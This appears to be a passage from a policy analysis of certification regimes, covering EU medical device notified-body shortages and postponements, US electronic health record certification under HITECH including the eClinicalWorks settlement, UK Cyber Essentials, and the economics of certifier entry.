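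In February 2026 the Commission was answering governments' questions about the proposed merger of the data laws (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026). By March more than a dozen member states had submitted changes to the text (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The 2022 rules continue to apply unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt the proposal.

If they do, the register will become a better measure of demand for the label, because firms will be free to run the same business without it. The register will also become harder to interpret, because nobody will have a list of the legal but unregistered intermediaries, and so there will be no reliable total to compare the number of labels with.

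## Medical devices: compulsory certification with too few certifiers

A data intermediary that skips the EU's label loses only a title and a logo, whereas a company cannot sell pacemakers in the EU without a certificate from a notified body. The law therefore guarantees demand for medical device certification, but there were too few certifiers. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in April 2017, made every notified body apply for designation again and required more products to be certified by those that passed.

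The EU sorts medical devices by risk. Makers of most products in the lowest class, such as sticking plasters, declare conformity themselves, while a notified body must assess medium- and high-risk devices. The MDR moved many products up a class. For example, the developer of an app that helps doctors assess photographs of moles could usually declare conformity alone under the older EU directives, but now needs a notified body because the MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in the medium-risk class or higher. Each file also takes more work, because the MDR demands stronger clinical evidence and, as AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details* explains, expects makers to keep updating their reports after a product goes on sale.

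### The breast implant scandal

For several years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces the failure partly to weak supervision of notified bodies. Each country designated and monitored its own. The bodies differed in how closely they examined clinical evidence and in their use of unannounced inspections, yet every CE marking gave access to the same market.

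In January 2013, regulators from different countries began auditing notified bodies together in a voluntary programme, which Maxwell describes in *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies*. Later that year, an EU regulation made joint audits compulsory for notified bodies that certify medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) kept that requirement but let the bodies' old designations lapse.

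### Three years to become a notified body

A would-be notified body applies to the authority in its own country and lists the types of device it wants to certify. The authority writes a preliminary report. A joint assessment team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, then studies the file and inspects the applicant together with the authority. They list the shortcomings, and the applicant draws up a plan to correct them. Once the authority is satisfied with the corrections, the team gives an opinion, a committee of national regulators makes a recommendation, and the country decides whether to designate the applicant. The other member states can still object before the designation takes effect. Medtech Insight's *No Quick Fix When It Comes To EU Medtech Notified Body Designations* counted 15 steps in the process.

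Designating a certifier under the MDR has taken 1,041 days on average. Certifiers could first apply in November 2017, so one that applied immediately and took the average time would have finished in October 2020, five months after the MDR was originally due to apply. The procedure has become faster, and the latest certifiers to qualify took 745 days.

The two slowest steps in the procedure do not involve the joint audit team, according to European Commission figures. They are the on-site check that the applicant has corrected its shortcomings, with a median of 245 days, and the wait between the joint team's opinion on the corrective plan and the national decision, with a median of 197 days. Joint audits therefore seem unlikely to be the main direct cause of the delay, though they may have lengthened the procedure indirectly by finding more shortcomings to correct.

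Most of those shortcomings concerned the applicants' procedures and resources. Staff are the hardest resource to find. The MDR requires anyone who reviews a product to have at least four years' experience with healthcare products, including two with the relevant technology, and manufacturers want to hire the same people. The shortage is worst for complex products such as active implants, which few notified bodies may certify. A body that wants to add a device type has to repeat the whole designation procedure, and only three of nine such requests had been completed by the time of the evaluation.

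Notified bodies' existing staff do not spend all their time on assessments. More than 30 per cent of posts, over 1,500, are administrative or supporting. According to MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), the official guidance, a body also faced a complete re-assessment three years after designation. The first to qualify therefore had to prepare for another full audit while the queue of manufacturers was growing.

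### From a shortage to a queue

In January 2023, almost six years after the EU adopted the MDR, 36 notified bodies held a designation and 26 applications were pending, according to the European Commission. The number of designated bodies has since passed 50. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) compiles regular surveys of all the notified bodies.

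| Date | Notified bodies | Applications received so far | Certificates issued so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 36 (January 2023) | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| October 2023 | 41 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| June 2024 | 50 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

From March 2023, the second column includes bodies that certify only diagnostic tests, of which there was one in February 2026. The number of applications falls at the end because a few bodies changed how they count them.

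The notified bodies had issued 25,034 certificates under the old directives, and those still valid were due to lapse by May 2024. In the six months to October 2022, they issued about 150 new certificates a month. At that rate, they would have issued roughly 5,000 in total by the deadline. The comparison is rough because some makers were dropping products and new certificates don't necessarily replace old ones one for one, but no plausible adjustment for these factors would close the gap.

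In February 2026, applications exceeded certificates by nearly 15,000, but not all of that gap was a backlog. About 9,700 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, and others had been refused or withdrawn. Only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones. The European Commission describes the 10,554 certificates issued by October 2024 as comparable with the number under the directives, but that number was 25,034, more than twice as many.

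Certification is also slow once a manufacturer has found a certifier. For a certificate covering both the manufacturer's quality system and a product, about half of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and almost a third take 19 to 24 months.

The number of new certificates issued each year may have peaked. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers the members of Team-NB, an association of notified bodies that account for about four-fifths of the market. Going by the survey's running totals, members issued about 4,800 new MDR certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025. New applications also fell, from about 6,400 to 5,000, so the decline may partly reflect weaker demand.

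### Four postponements

When certification is compulsory and there are too few certifiers, legislators eventually have to choose between removing products from hospitals and postponing the deadline. The EU postponed the deadline for medical devices and, under a related regulation, for *in vitro diagnostics* (tests on blood and other samples).

| Law | What it postponed | New dates | Main reasons |
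|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2020/561 (April 2020) | Start of the MDR | May 2021 instead of May 2020 | Pandemic |
| Regulation 2022/112 (January 2022) | End of the transition for diagnostics | 2025 to 2027, by risk | Pandemic, too few certifiers |
| Regulation 2023/607 (March 2023) | End of the transition for medical devices | December 2027 for higher-risk devices, December 2028 for the rest | Too few certifiers, unprepared manufacturers |
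| Regulation 2024/1860 (June 2024) | End of the transition for diagnostics, again | December 2027 to December 2029, by risk | Too few certifiers |

Regulation 2023/607 was the most important of these. The European Commission proposed it in January 2023, warning that too little certification capacity and unprepared manufacturers threatened the supply of devices. The Parliament and the Council passed it within about ten weeks.

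The extension came with conditions meant to stop manufacturers from waiting for the next one. Manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract with it by September 2024, and they could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. Certificates that had already expired could also be extended, on stricter terms. According to *Important notification* (2023), from the Romanian regulator ANMDMR, one way to qualify was to have signed a contract for the new assessment before the old certificate expired.

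The postponement kept products on sale, but it also left devices on the market that no notified body had assessed against the stricter rules. It did little for firms with new products, such as start-ups with a first device, which still had to wait for a notified body. The extra time applied only to devices with an old certificate and to those whose makers had declared conformity themselves before 26 May 2021 and now needed a notified body for the first time.

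### Devices withdrawn or delayed

Surveys show that manufacturers have cut their product ranges, but estimates of how far vary. Companies and health professionals gave the Commission figures ranging from 20 to 53 per cent for the share of medical devices leaving the EU market. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, more than half of device companies in the EU have reduced their portfolios.

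The effect on *orphan devices*, which serve small groups of patients, is probably the most serious. In a 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, only 52 per cent of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the MDR, and 29 per cent planned to move none. A certificate costs much the same however many units the manufacturer sells. Manufacturers told the Commission that they had dropped products because the revenue did not justify the approval, sales were low, or the product was near the end of its life.

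That last reason would apply under any rules, so a count of discontinued products overstates the MDR's effect. A manufacturers' association survey with 393 responses gives a better indication. Of the firms that were discontinuing products in the EU, 58 per cent planned to keep selling them elsewhere, so those products were evidently still worth making.

In a survey of 1,251 European hospital pharmacists, 61 per cent said device shortages were a problem where they worked. Supply chain disruptions also cause shortages, however, and pharmacists cannot always tell the cause. Since January 2025 manufacturers have had to warn authorities before an interruption in supply that could seriously harm patients. The authorities had received about 40 such warnings by the time of the evaluation, roughly a third of them for devices with no alternative. That is far fewer than one might expect from the surveys,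 but many older devices can stay on sale until 2027 or 2028, and the warning duty does not cover every withdrawal.

The European Commission concluded that nobody can yet credibly estimate how much the regulations alone have reduced the availability of devices, because there was never a reliable count of how many were on sale beforehand.

### Did manufacturers apply too late?

Team-NB (2023), which represents certifiers, attributed part of the queue to manufacturers, arguing that many were not applying in time and that many applications had incomplete technical files. It was confident that its members could handle all the remaining certificates within the extended deadlines.

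In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In an earlier survey, 71 per cent of notified bodies found more than half of the clinical reports incomplete or inaccurate. Manufacturers account for 58 per cent of the time that certification takes, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises survey results from August 2025. The Commission's evaluation puts the split closer to even.

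Nearly all these figures come from notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming applicants. Application counts are harder to slant, and they also suggest that firms waited. By October 2022, 19 months before the original deadline, notified bodies had received only 8,120 applications to replace some 25,000 certificates. The largest four-month increase in the series, more than 5,500 applications, came between February and June 2024, which included the new deadline for applying.

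But manufacturers' late applications cannot explain why those who did apply waited so long. In October 2022 the notified bodies had four applications for every certificate they had issued. If late applications had been the main problem, the certifiers would have had spare capacity that year. The shortage of certifiers also caused some of the lateness. A manufacturer could not apply to a body that was still waiting for its own designation, and the official count leaves out firms that a certifier turned away before they filed.

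Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3 per cent of the total. The most common reason was that the device fell outside the body's designation, ahead of incomplete files. Such a refusal can mean that the manufacturer applied to the wrong body, or that too few bodies cover that type of device.

The shortage of certifiers was probably the main cause of delay until about 2023, and unprepared manufacturers have probably mattered more since. EU Monitor's copy of the 2023 postponement names small and medium-sized firms in particular as unready for the complex new requirements. By late 2025 the Commission's evaluation found that stakeholders no longer saw certifiers' capacity as a main problem for medical devices, although they still did for diagnostics. Their complaints had shifted to cost, unpredictable procedures and differences between notified bodies. Each postponement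 may also have added to the delay, since a firm that expects another extension has less reason to pay for an assessment now.

### The reform proposal

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, links the proposal to the evaluation's findings of unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients.

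The proposal would mostly reduce the work that reaches notified bodies. It would relax the classification of certain devices, drop the fixed five-year renewal cycle for certificates, create a faster route for breakthrough products and make certifiers' timelines more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Four days before the proposal, the Commission published separate draft rules on notified bodies' procedures, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026). Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected the Commission's plan to exempt most medical AI from the AI Act, so medical AI will stay fully under the Act.

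Ending the renewal cycle should free a lot of capacity, because otherwise every certificate issued since 2021 would come back for a full review within five years, just as the last of the old devices arrive. But certifiers may also lose chances to catch a manufacturer that has changed its product. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, objected in July 2026 that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits, and it warned again about fewer independent checks in *Medizinprodukte*, a press release of 8 December. Its members earn money from audits, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, was PIP's notified body, but the objection still has force because PIP knew when its auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone from them.

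The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final law, and the transition for higher-risk devices ends in December 2027. If negotiations run late, they may have to decide on a fifth postponement first.

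## Electronic health records in the United States: a scheme that was used

Companies in the United States can sell software for electronic health records, the digital versions of patients' charts, without having it certified. Most of the systems that hospitals buy are certified anyway, because the federal government has made payments to hospitals and doctors that depend on their use of certified software. These payments began with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which Congress passed in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus.

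### Paying the buyers

The subsidies went to the doctors and hospitals that bought the software, not to the companies that had to get it certified. A doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years through Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Hospitals received about $21 billion, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), or roughly $4 million to $5 million each. Doctors and hospitals together received well over $30 billion.

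To qualify, recipients had to show "meaningful use" of a system, not just buy one. In the first stage, doctors had to meet 15 core objectives for recording and reporting clinical information, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*. Later stages required more. From 2015, Medicare also cut its payments to those who did not take part. Under the statute, only certified software counted, according to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs the certification programme.

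A company selling uncertified software was therefore asking a hospital to give up millions of dollars. Hospitals would have raised this with its sales staff at every meeting, which is more effective publicity for certification than a regulator's factsheet.

The certificate also had a smaller legal use. American law restricts gifts from hospitals to doctors who send them patients, but a safe harbour lets hospitals donate record software that can exchange data with other systems. ONC's certifiers could confirm that a product met this condition, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Establishes The Permanent Certification Program For EHR Technology*.

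### A temporary programme first

Payments were due to start in 2011, but in early 2010 there was still no federal certification programme. ONC decided to run a simple temporary programme while it designed a permanent one. It issued the temporary programme's rules in June 2010, in *Establishment of the Temporary Certification Program for Health Information Technology*, and finished the first set of product criteria the following month.

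| | Temporary programme, 2010 to 2012 | Permanent programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | ONC | ONC |
| Who checks the certifier | ONC | An accreditor approved by ONC, then ONC itself |
| Who tests the product | The certifier | An accredited laboratory |
| Who issues the certificate | The certifier | The certifier, after the laboratory's test |

The main shortcut was to skip accreditation. A would-be certifier applied directly to ONC and showed that it could test and certify record systems, according to ONC's *Temporary Certification Program FAQs*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, helped provide the test methods. When a product passed, the certifier reported it to ONC, which added it to a public list.

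ONC authorised the first two certifiers about two months after issuing the rules, and the first certified products followed that autumn, less than two years after the Act. One of the certifiers, the Certification Commission for Healthcare Information Technology, had been certifying record systems since 2006, which gave ONC an advantage that the GDPR's regulators did not have.

The permanent rules, issued in January 2011, allowed only one approved accreditor at a time, which ONC chose by competition (HIT Consultant, 2011). Certifiers must renew their status every three years and may certify only products tested by an accredited laboratory. ONC had planned to authorise permanent certifiers from January 2012. According to its *Certification Programs & Policy*, the temporary programme was to run until that summer, but it lasted until October. The delay did little harm because the temporary certifiers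 kept working.

Many software companies sought certification. ONC counted roughly 1,400 certified products from about 1,000 developers under the 2011 criteria, and roughly 1,100 from 800 developers under the stricter 2014 criteria.

### Adoption before and after

The share of non-federal hospitals with an electronic record system rose from 9.4 per cent in 2008 to 83.8 per cent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. By 2021 the hospital share had reached about 96 per cent, and the share of office-based doctors with such a system had risen from about 17 to 78 per cent.

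*The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* notes that the surveys behind these series counted any system that combined patient data, medication, doctors' notes and test results up to 2013, but only certified systems from 2014. The rise is far too large for this change of definition to explain. It is harder to say whether the payments caused the rise, because hospitals were computerising before 2009 and software was getting better and cheaper.

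### How much the payments caused

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, from 2008 to 2015. The ineligible hospitals were specialised institutions. The American Hospital Association (2016), reporting on an earlier study, lists rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals as ineligible. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

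The method, known as *difference-in-differences*, takes the second group's change as an estimate of what would have happened to the first without the money:

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, the effect was particularly strong in for-profit hospitals, as one would expect of a financial incentive.

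The two groups were not on similar paths before 2009, as the estimate requires. Ineligible hospitals had barely begun to buy these systems. New technology usually spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so general hospitals might have been about to speed up anyway while psychiatric hospitals were still years from doing so. If so, 7.8 points is too high. The researchers accepted that many hospitals might have adopted the systems without the payments, Healthcare Innovation reported.

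Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014) estimated a much smaller effect in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. Adoption among the independent hospitals they studied rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011. They calculated that it would have reached 67 per cent without the Act, which would mean the payments account for about a third of the increase. They also estimated that adoption would have reached 77 per cent by 2013 without the Act, so the payments brought it forward by roughly two years. Because the payments also went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each additional adoption cost $48 million.

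The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Dranove and colleagues started from 48 per cent adoption, compared with 9.4 per cent in the national figures for the same year, which suggests that they accepted much less complete systems. Their study also stopped in 2011, when the payments had only just begun. A hospital that had a partial system in 2008 and used the money to complete it would count as a success in one study but not in the other.

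For doctors the evidence is weaker still. *Impact of the HITECH Act on physicians' adoption of electronic health records* (2016), a study led by Stephen Mennemeyer of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, used models of how new products spread. In the best known, the Bass model, the chance that a doctor without a system adopts one in a given year is

p + qF

where F is the share of doctors who already have one, p is the influence of outside factors such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. The researchers fitted this model and a more flexible one to data for 2001 to 2013 on any electronic system, and for 2006 to 2013 on basic ones, to see whether the programme had shifted the existing curve. It had a weak effect at most, and imitation accounted for most of the growth, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

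Mennemeyer described imitation broadly, as doctors copying their peers or responding to mandates, and the coming cut in Medicare payments was a mandate of sorts. If the subsidy persuaded one practice to buy a system and the practice next door copied it, the model would count the second purchase as imitation, even though the subsidy had led to it.

All three studies concern the purchase of record systems, and the payments must have had a larger effect on certification. Even if every hospital would have computerised by 2013 without the payments, suppliers would have had little reason to put product after product through federal tests. With the payments, a product without a certificate was almost impossible to sell to a hospital. The Certification Commission had certified well over a hundred products before the payments, so there was already some demand, but nothing suggests that nearly the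 whole market would have sought certification without them.

### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

Although certification was universal, some certified products did not work as they should. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American suppliers, and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company had deceived the certifier to obtain its certificate.

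The criteria required software to look up any drug in a complete database of standard codes, but the certification test used 16 of them. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks typed those 16 codes directly into its program, which then passed without the required capability. It also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of users' actions, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for dangerous drug combinations, and could not properly transfer patients' data to a competitor's system. The company settled without any finding of liability, so these remain allegations.

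Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, uncovered the problem after the certifier had failed to. He sued under the False Claims Act, which allows private individuals to bring cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and received about $30 million. The suit was possible because public money depended on the certificate. Each doctor who claimed a payment for using the software unknowingly submitted a false claim, and the company was responsible for causing it. If Tarn tricked its auditor into issuing a GDPR certificate, no subsidy claims would depend on it, so a whistleblower could not expect a comparable reward.

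The settlement also required eClinicalWorks to hire an independent body to review its software quality for five years, give customers updated versions free, and move their data to another supplier without penalty if they asked.

This kind of cheating is easier when developers know a test's contents in advance. In 2020 ONC added a check that is harder to rig, requiring developers to test certified products where customers use them and to publish the results. Developers still run these tests themselves, so they could falsify the results too. ONC has since largely retreated from this requirement, enforcing it from the 2026 reporting year only for the interfaces through which other programs read patients' records. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule, would make that change permanent and estimates that this would save $33.6 million a year.

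### Records that still do not travel

Congress also wanted patients' records to follow them from one hospital to the next, which has been much harder to achieve than adoption. A certificate shows that a product can send and receive records in a test, but it does not require the developer to connect it to a competitor's product at a reasonable price. Hospitals also may not want to make it easier for patients to leave.

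Congress responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which prohibits *information blocking*, meaning unreasonable interference with the exchange of health records. Developers of certified software also had to provide a standard interface by the end of 2022, so that other companies' apps could retrieve the data.

One exception in the rules lets a developer refuse, as infeasible, certain requests by outside companies to change records in its system. ONC's 2025 proposal described an "extremely acute" concern that developers were abusing this exception to shut out other companies' products. By then, HITECH was 16 years old and nearly every hospital used certified software.

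### The cost to small developers

ONC estimates that software for just one criterion, sending and receiving a summary when a patient changes hospitals, takes 3,000 to 4,000 hours to develop. At the $139 an hour that ONC assumes, that is $417,000 to $556,000, with another $63,000 to $83,000 a year for maintenance. Before ONC narrowed the requirement to test products in real use, the testing cost developers about $110,000 a year on average. A company with ten clinics as customers has to write much the same code as one with a thousand hospitals.

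The number of developers has fallen. At the end of 2024, 336 submitted plans for real-world tests, 93 fewer than ONC had expected in 2020, or a loss of about 19 a year. Certification costs probably contributed, but small suppliers also leave software markets when larger ones buy them or win their customers, and the end of the subsidies removed a reason to enter this one. The government's figures do not separate these causes.

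### Adding and removing criteria in 2025 and 2026

ONC can use certification to change software across American healthcare, and it has done so for new purposes in successive rules. In summer 2025, ONC added or revised criteria for electronic prescribing, information on what a patient's insurance will pay for a drug, and requests for insurers' prior approval. The medical schools' association AAMC noted that developers had to modify their products.

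In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to National Law Review. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. The government expects the rule to save $1.5 billion and has postponed its decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lower barriers to entry will bring more competition and give doctors more choice.

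The cuts include a transparency requirement for predictive tools, such as software that warns of sepsis. Since January 2025, certified products with such tools had to give users 31 pieces of information about them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). In the proposal, ONC estimated that keeping this information up to date took between zero and 1,370 hours a year per product, a range too wide to show whether the requirement was a serious burden. A large hospital group can still demand the information in its contracts, but a small clinic has little bargaining power.

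### Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

The British government used its own purchasing to create demand for a much simpler certificate. Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, covers five basic protections against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts, and defences against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a firm completes a questionnaire, which a certifier reviews. This costs the smallest firms a few hundred pounds. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical test. Both certificates last a year.

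Since October 2014 suppliers have needed the certificate for central government contracts that involve handling personal data or providing certain IT services. Unlike the purchasing rule planned for the US Cyber Trust Mark, this requirement took effect when firms could already obtain the certificate.

By the mid-2020s certifiers were issuing more than 30,000 basic certificates a year. Each lasts a year, so there are roughly as many holders. That is many more than any voluntary scheme in the EU's data laws has, but only around 2 per cent of the UK's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees. Most British businesses never bid for a government contract, whereas nearly every American hospital treats Medicare patients.

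## How approval procedures and a lack of certifiers stop schemes

The American and British governments could require certificates for record systems and suppliers because firms could already get them. In several other regimes, firms had no certificate to apply for because approvals took years, too few certifiers came forward, or governments could not agree on the criteria.

### Approvals in sequence

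Suppose the authority responsible for Tarn's archive certificate divides the work into six steps of nine months each. If each step waits for the one before, the first certifier is ready after 6 × 9 = 54 months. If some steps overlap, it takes half as long.

| Step | Months, one after another | Months, with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the criteria | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Approve the criteria | 10–18 | 10–18 |
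| Adopt them as law | 19–27 | 19–27 |
| Write the test methods | 28–36 | 10–18 |
| Write the rules for accrediting certifiers | 37–45 | 10–18 |
| Accredit the first certifier | 46–54 | 19–27 |

The schedule in the last column is shorter only because the authority starts on the test methods and accreditation rules while the criteria are still a draft. If the approving body changes the criteria in month 18, the authority has to redo nine months of work. The first certifier is then ready in month 36, still a year and a half earlier than if the authority had waited for the final criteria.

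Real procedures tend to look more like the middle column, sometimes because the rules require it, as with accreditation under the GDPR and the US Cyber Trust Mark. The EUCC took 57 months, which the European Commission blamed mainly on complex approval procedures.

A procedure with more steps also has more points at which it can fail. If each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Overlapping the steps does not improve those odds, because the scheme still needs all of them. The calculation is too pessimistic where drafters can revise a rejected text and try again. But a government that objects to the purpose of the criteria will probably reject the second draft too, and if its consent is necessary, speeding up the other five steps will not get the scheme approved. The EU's cloud scheme has been stalled in this way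 for years.

### When it pays to become a certifier

Once the rules exist, a private company has to decide whether to become a certifier. Let F be the fixed cost of getting accredited and m the margin on each certificate, meaning the fee minus the cost of the audit. A certifier that issues n certificates earns nm − F, so entry pays only if

n > F/m

The impact assessment for the new Cybersecurity Act contains figures that give a rough idea of F and m. European Commission staff used Slovak prices for accreditation, which come to €8,540 at the start and €800 a year afterwards. The prices are for bodies that certify cybersecurity professionals, so an archive certifier might pay more or less. The staff also put the average cost of an employee at €56,500 a year and a typical security audit at about €30,000. Suppose that a would-be archive certifier needs two people for a year to write procedures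 and train auditors, and that each audit costs it €24,000 to carry out. Leaving out the small annual fee,

F = 8,540 + (2 × 56,500) = €121,540

m = 30,000 − 24,000 = €6,000

F/m ≈ 20.3

The certifier therefore needs 21 certificates to make a profit. If Tarn has sixty competitors and customers persuade only twenty of them to apply, no certifier will enter. If thirty apply, one certifier would make money, but two splitting the market would both lose money. The single certifier could then raise its price, which would drive some applicants away.

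Most of F is staff time, so waiving the accreditation fee would lower the threshold only from 21 certificates to 19. In Slovakia, where the fee is modest, only a public centre was certifying cybersecurity auditors in September 2025, and that centre and one private body were certifying cybersecurity managers. The market for such certificates in a small country may be too small to support more certifiers.

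Uncertainty about whether and when a scheme will open raises the threshold, the number of certificates a certifier needs to justify the risk. If the scheme has only an even chance of ever opening, Tarn's certifier needs 41. If it hires early and keeps one of its two specialists on the payroll through a two-year delay, it needs 40. Slow approvals thus discourage certifiers as well as delaying them. Legal risk also raises the threshold. Regulators can fine certifiers up to €10 million or 2 per cent of their worldwide turnover, as Rotem Medzini notes in *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*. If Tarn's certifier sets aside €1,000 per certificate for fines and lawsuits, its margin falls to €5,000 and the threshold rises to 25.

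A company that already certifies something similar can start certifying under a new scheme more easily because it has trained auditors and written procedures. According to *Big Third-Party Certifiers and the Construction of Transnational Regulation*, a few certifiers have expanded into a growing number of sectors and become regulators' preferred advisers. Having auditors and procedures already in place may explain why certifiers quickly took up the EUCC, which builds on an existing standard.

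These numbers are only illustrative. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board first gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion, and later a positive one with reservations. The condition also explains little about medical devices. Compulsory certification in that sector guaranteed far more customers than any certifier needed, and the shortage of certifiers came from the queue for designation and a lack of qualified staff.

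### Certifiers and applicants waiting for each other

A certifier decides whether to offer certification based on how many firms will apply, and a firm decides whether to apply based on whether there will be a certifier. Suppose a firm like Tarn spends €10,000 preparing for the audit, and the certificate is worth €5,000 more than its total cost to the firm.

| | Thirty firms prepare | No firm prepares |
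|---|---|---|
| **A certifier enters** | Certifier gains €58,460; each firm gains €5,000 | Certifier loses €121,540 |
| **No certifier enters** | Each firm loses €10,000 | Nobody gains or loses |

Everyone does best when certifiers enter and firms prepare (top left cell). But if neither has happened yet (bottom right), a certifier that enters alone loses €121,540 and a firm that prepares alone loses €10,000, so each waits for the other. The register can stay empty even though the scheme would benefit all of them.

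In its financial plans for ENISA, the European Commission expects a new cybersecurity scheme to bring in no significant fee income in its first three years, and enough to cover only half of its maintenance costs in the next two. A private certifier whose income grew that slowly would need several years of reserves.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a weak counterexample. More than ten companies volunteered as certifiers before there was anything to certify, which showed interest, but the FCC's approval was conditional and the main expense of accreditation comes later.

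### Politics and dependence on one body

Giving the drafters more staff or money would not have settled the cloud dispute, because governments disagreed about policy rather than about how to test a service.

Politics can also determine how many approvals a scheme needs. The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR would have let it adopt detailed rules under almost 50 provisions. Member states objected. In Medzini's account, the Council, which represents them, instead had the national regulators and the European Data Protection Board approve certification criteria. It also brought in accredited private certifiers. Parliament wanted the regulators to issue the certificates themselves, based on audits by accredited experts. The final law mostly followed the Council, but it included a European seal and limited how long certificates and accreditations last.

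Under Parliament's version, private companies would not have had to decide whether to become certifiers, though they would still have had to supply auditors. It might not have been faster, since the regulators were short of staff. The many steps in the process resulted from a bargain over who would control the certificates, so removing a step now would reopen that bargain.

A scheme can also stall because it depends on one organisation. After UL Solutions came under review and then withdrew, the American programme needed a new lead administrator before it could continue. This kind of delay is easier to prevent than a political dispute. The FCC could have named a deputy with access to the same drafts, or let its own staff finish the technical work. A deputy costs money and may never be needed, but the delay lasted more than a year.

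### Missing standards and scarce staff

Some of these problems are recurring under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* scheduled the first standards for the third quarter of 2026. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the standards organisation ETSI had only just started the approval process for 17 of them.

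Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 June 2026, and Article 35 says they "shall strive" to have enough of them by 11 December 2026 (Springlex, *Article 35 Notification*, 2024). The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) pointed out that there were none on 8 September and that each designation takes months.

Late standards also increase the demand for notified bodies. Without the standards, makers of products such as baby monitors cannot assess themselves, so they join the queue with makers of higher-risk products, which need an outside assessment either way. Something similar has already happened with the EU's security rules for radio equipment. According to NMi's *The CRA Deadline Is Fixed. Assessment Capacity Isn't*, manufacturers that did not fully apply the standards had to go to a limited number of notified bodies,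 and many now wait longer. NMi is a testing company and gains from early bookings, but the rules do work as it describes.

Would-be certifiers also need to know what competence they must show. ENISA published its guidance on this in June 2026, the month designation opened, according to CADE's *ENISA outlines competence requirements for Cyber Resilience Act notified bodies* (2026). A company that waited for the guidance before hiring had six months until the December target.

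The authorities need the same kinds of specialists as the certifiers. ENISA grew from about 83 full-time posts in 2017 to 111 in 2024, while its main activities rose from five to 13. The European Commission counts nine posts for all the agency's certification work, from drafting schemes to promoting them. *Adhering to GDPR codes of conduct* (2019) noted that many data protection regulators had already complained of too few resources and would have to hire specialists for accreditation work.

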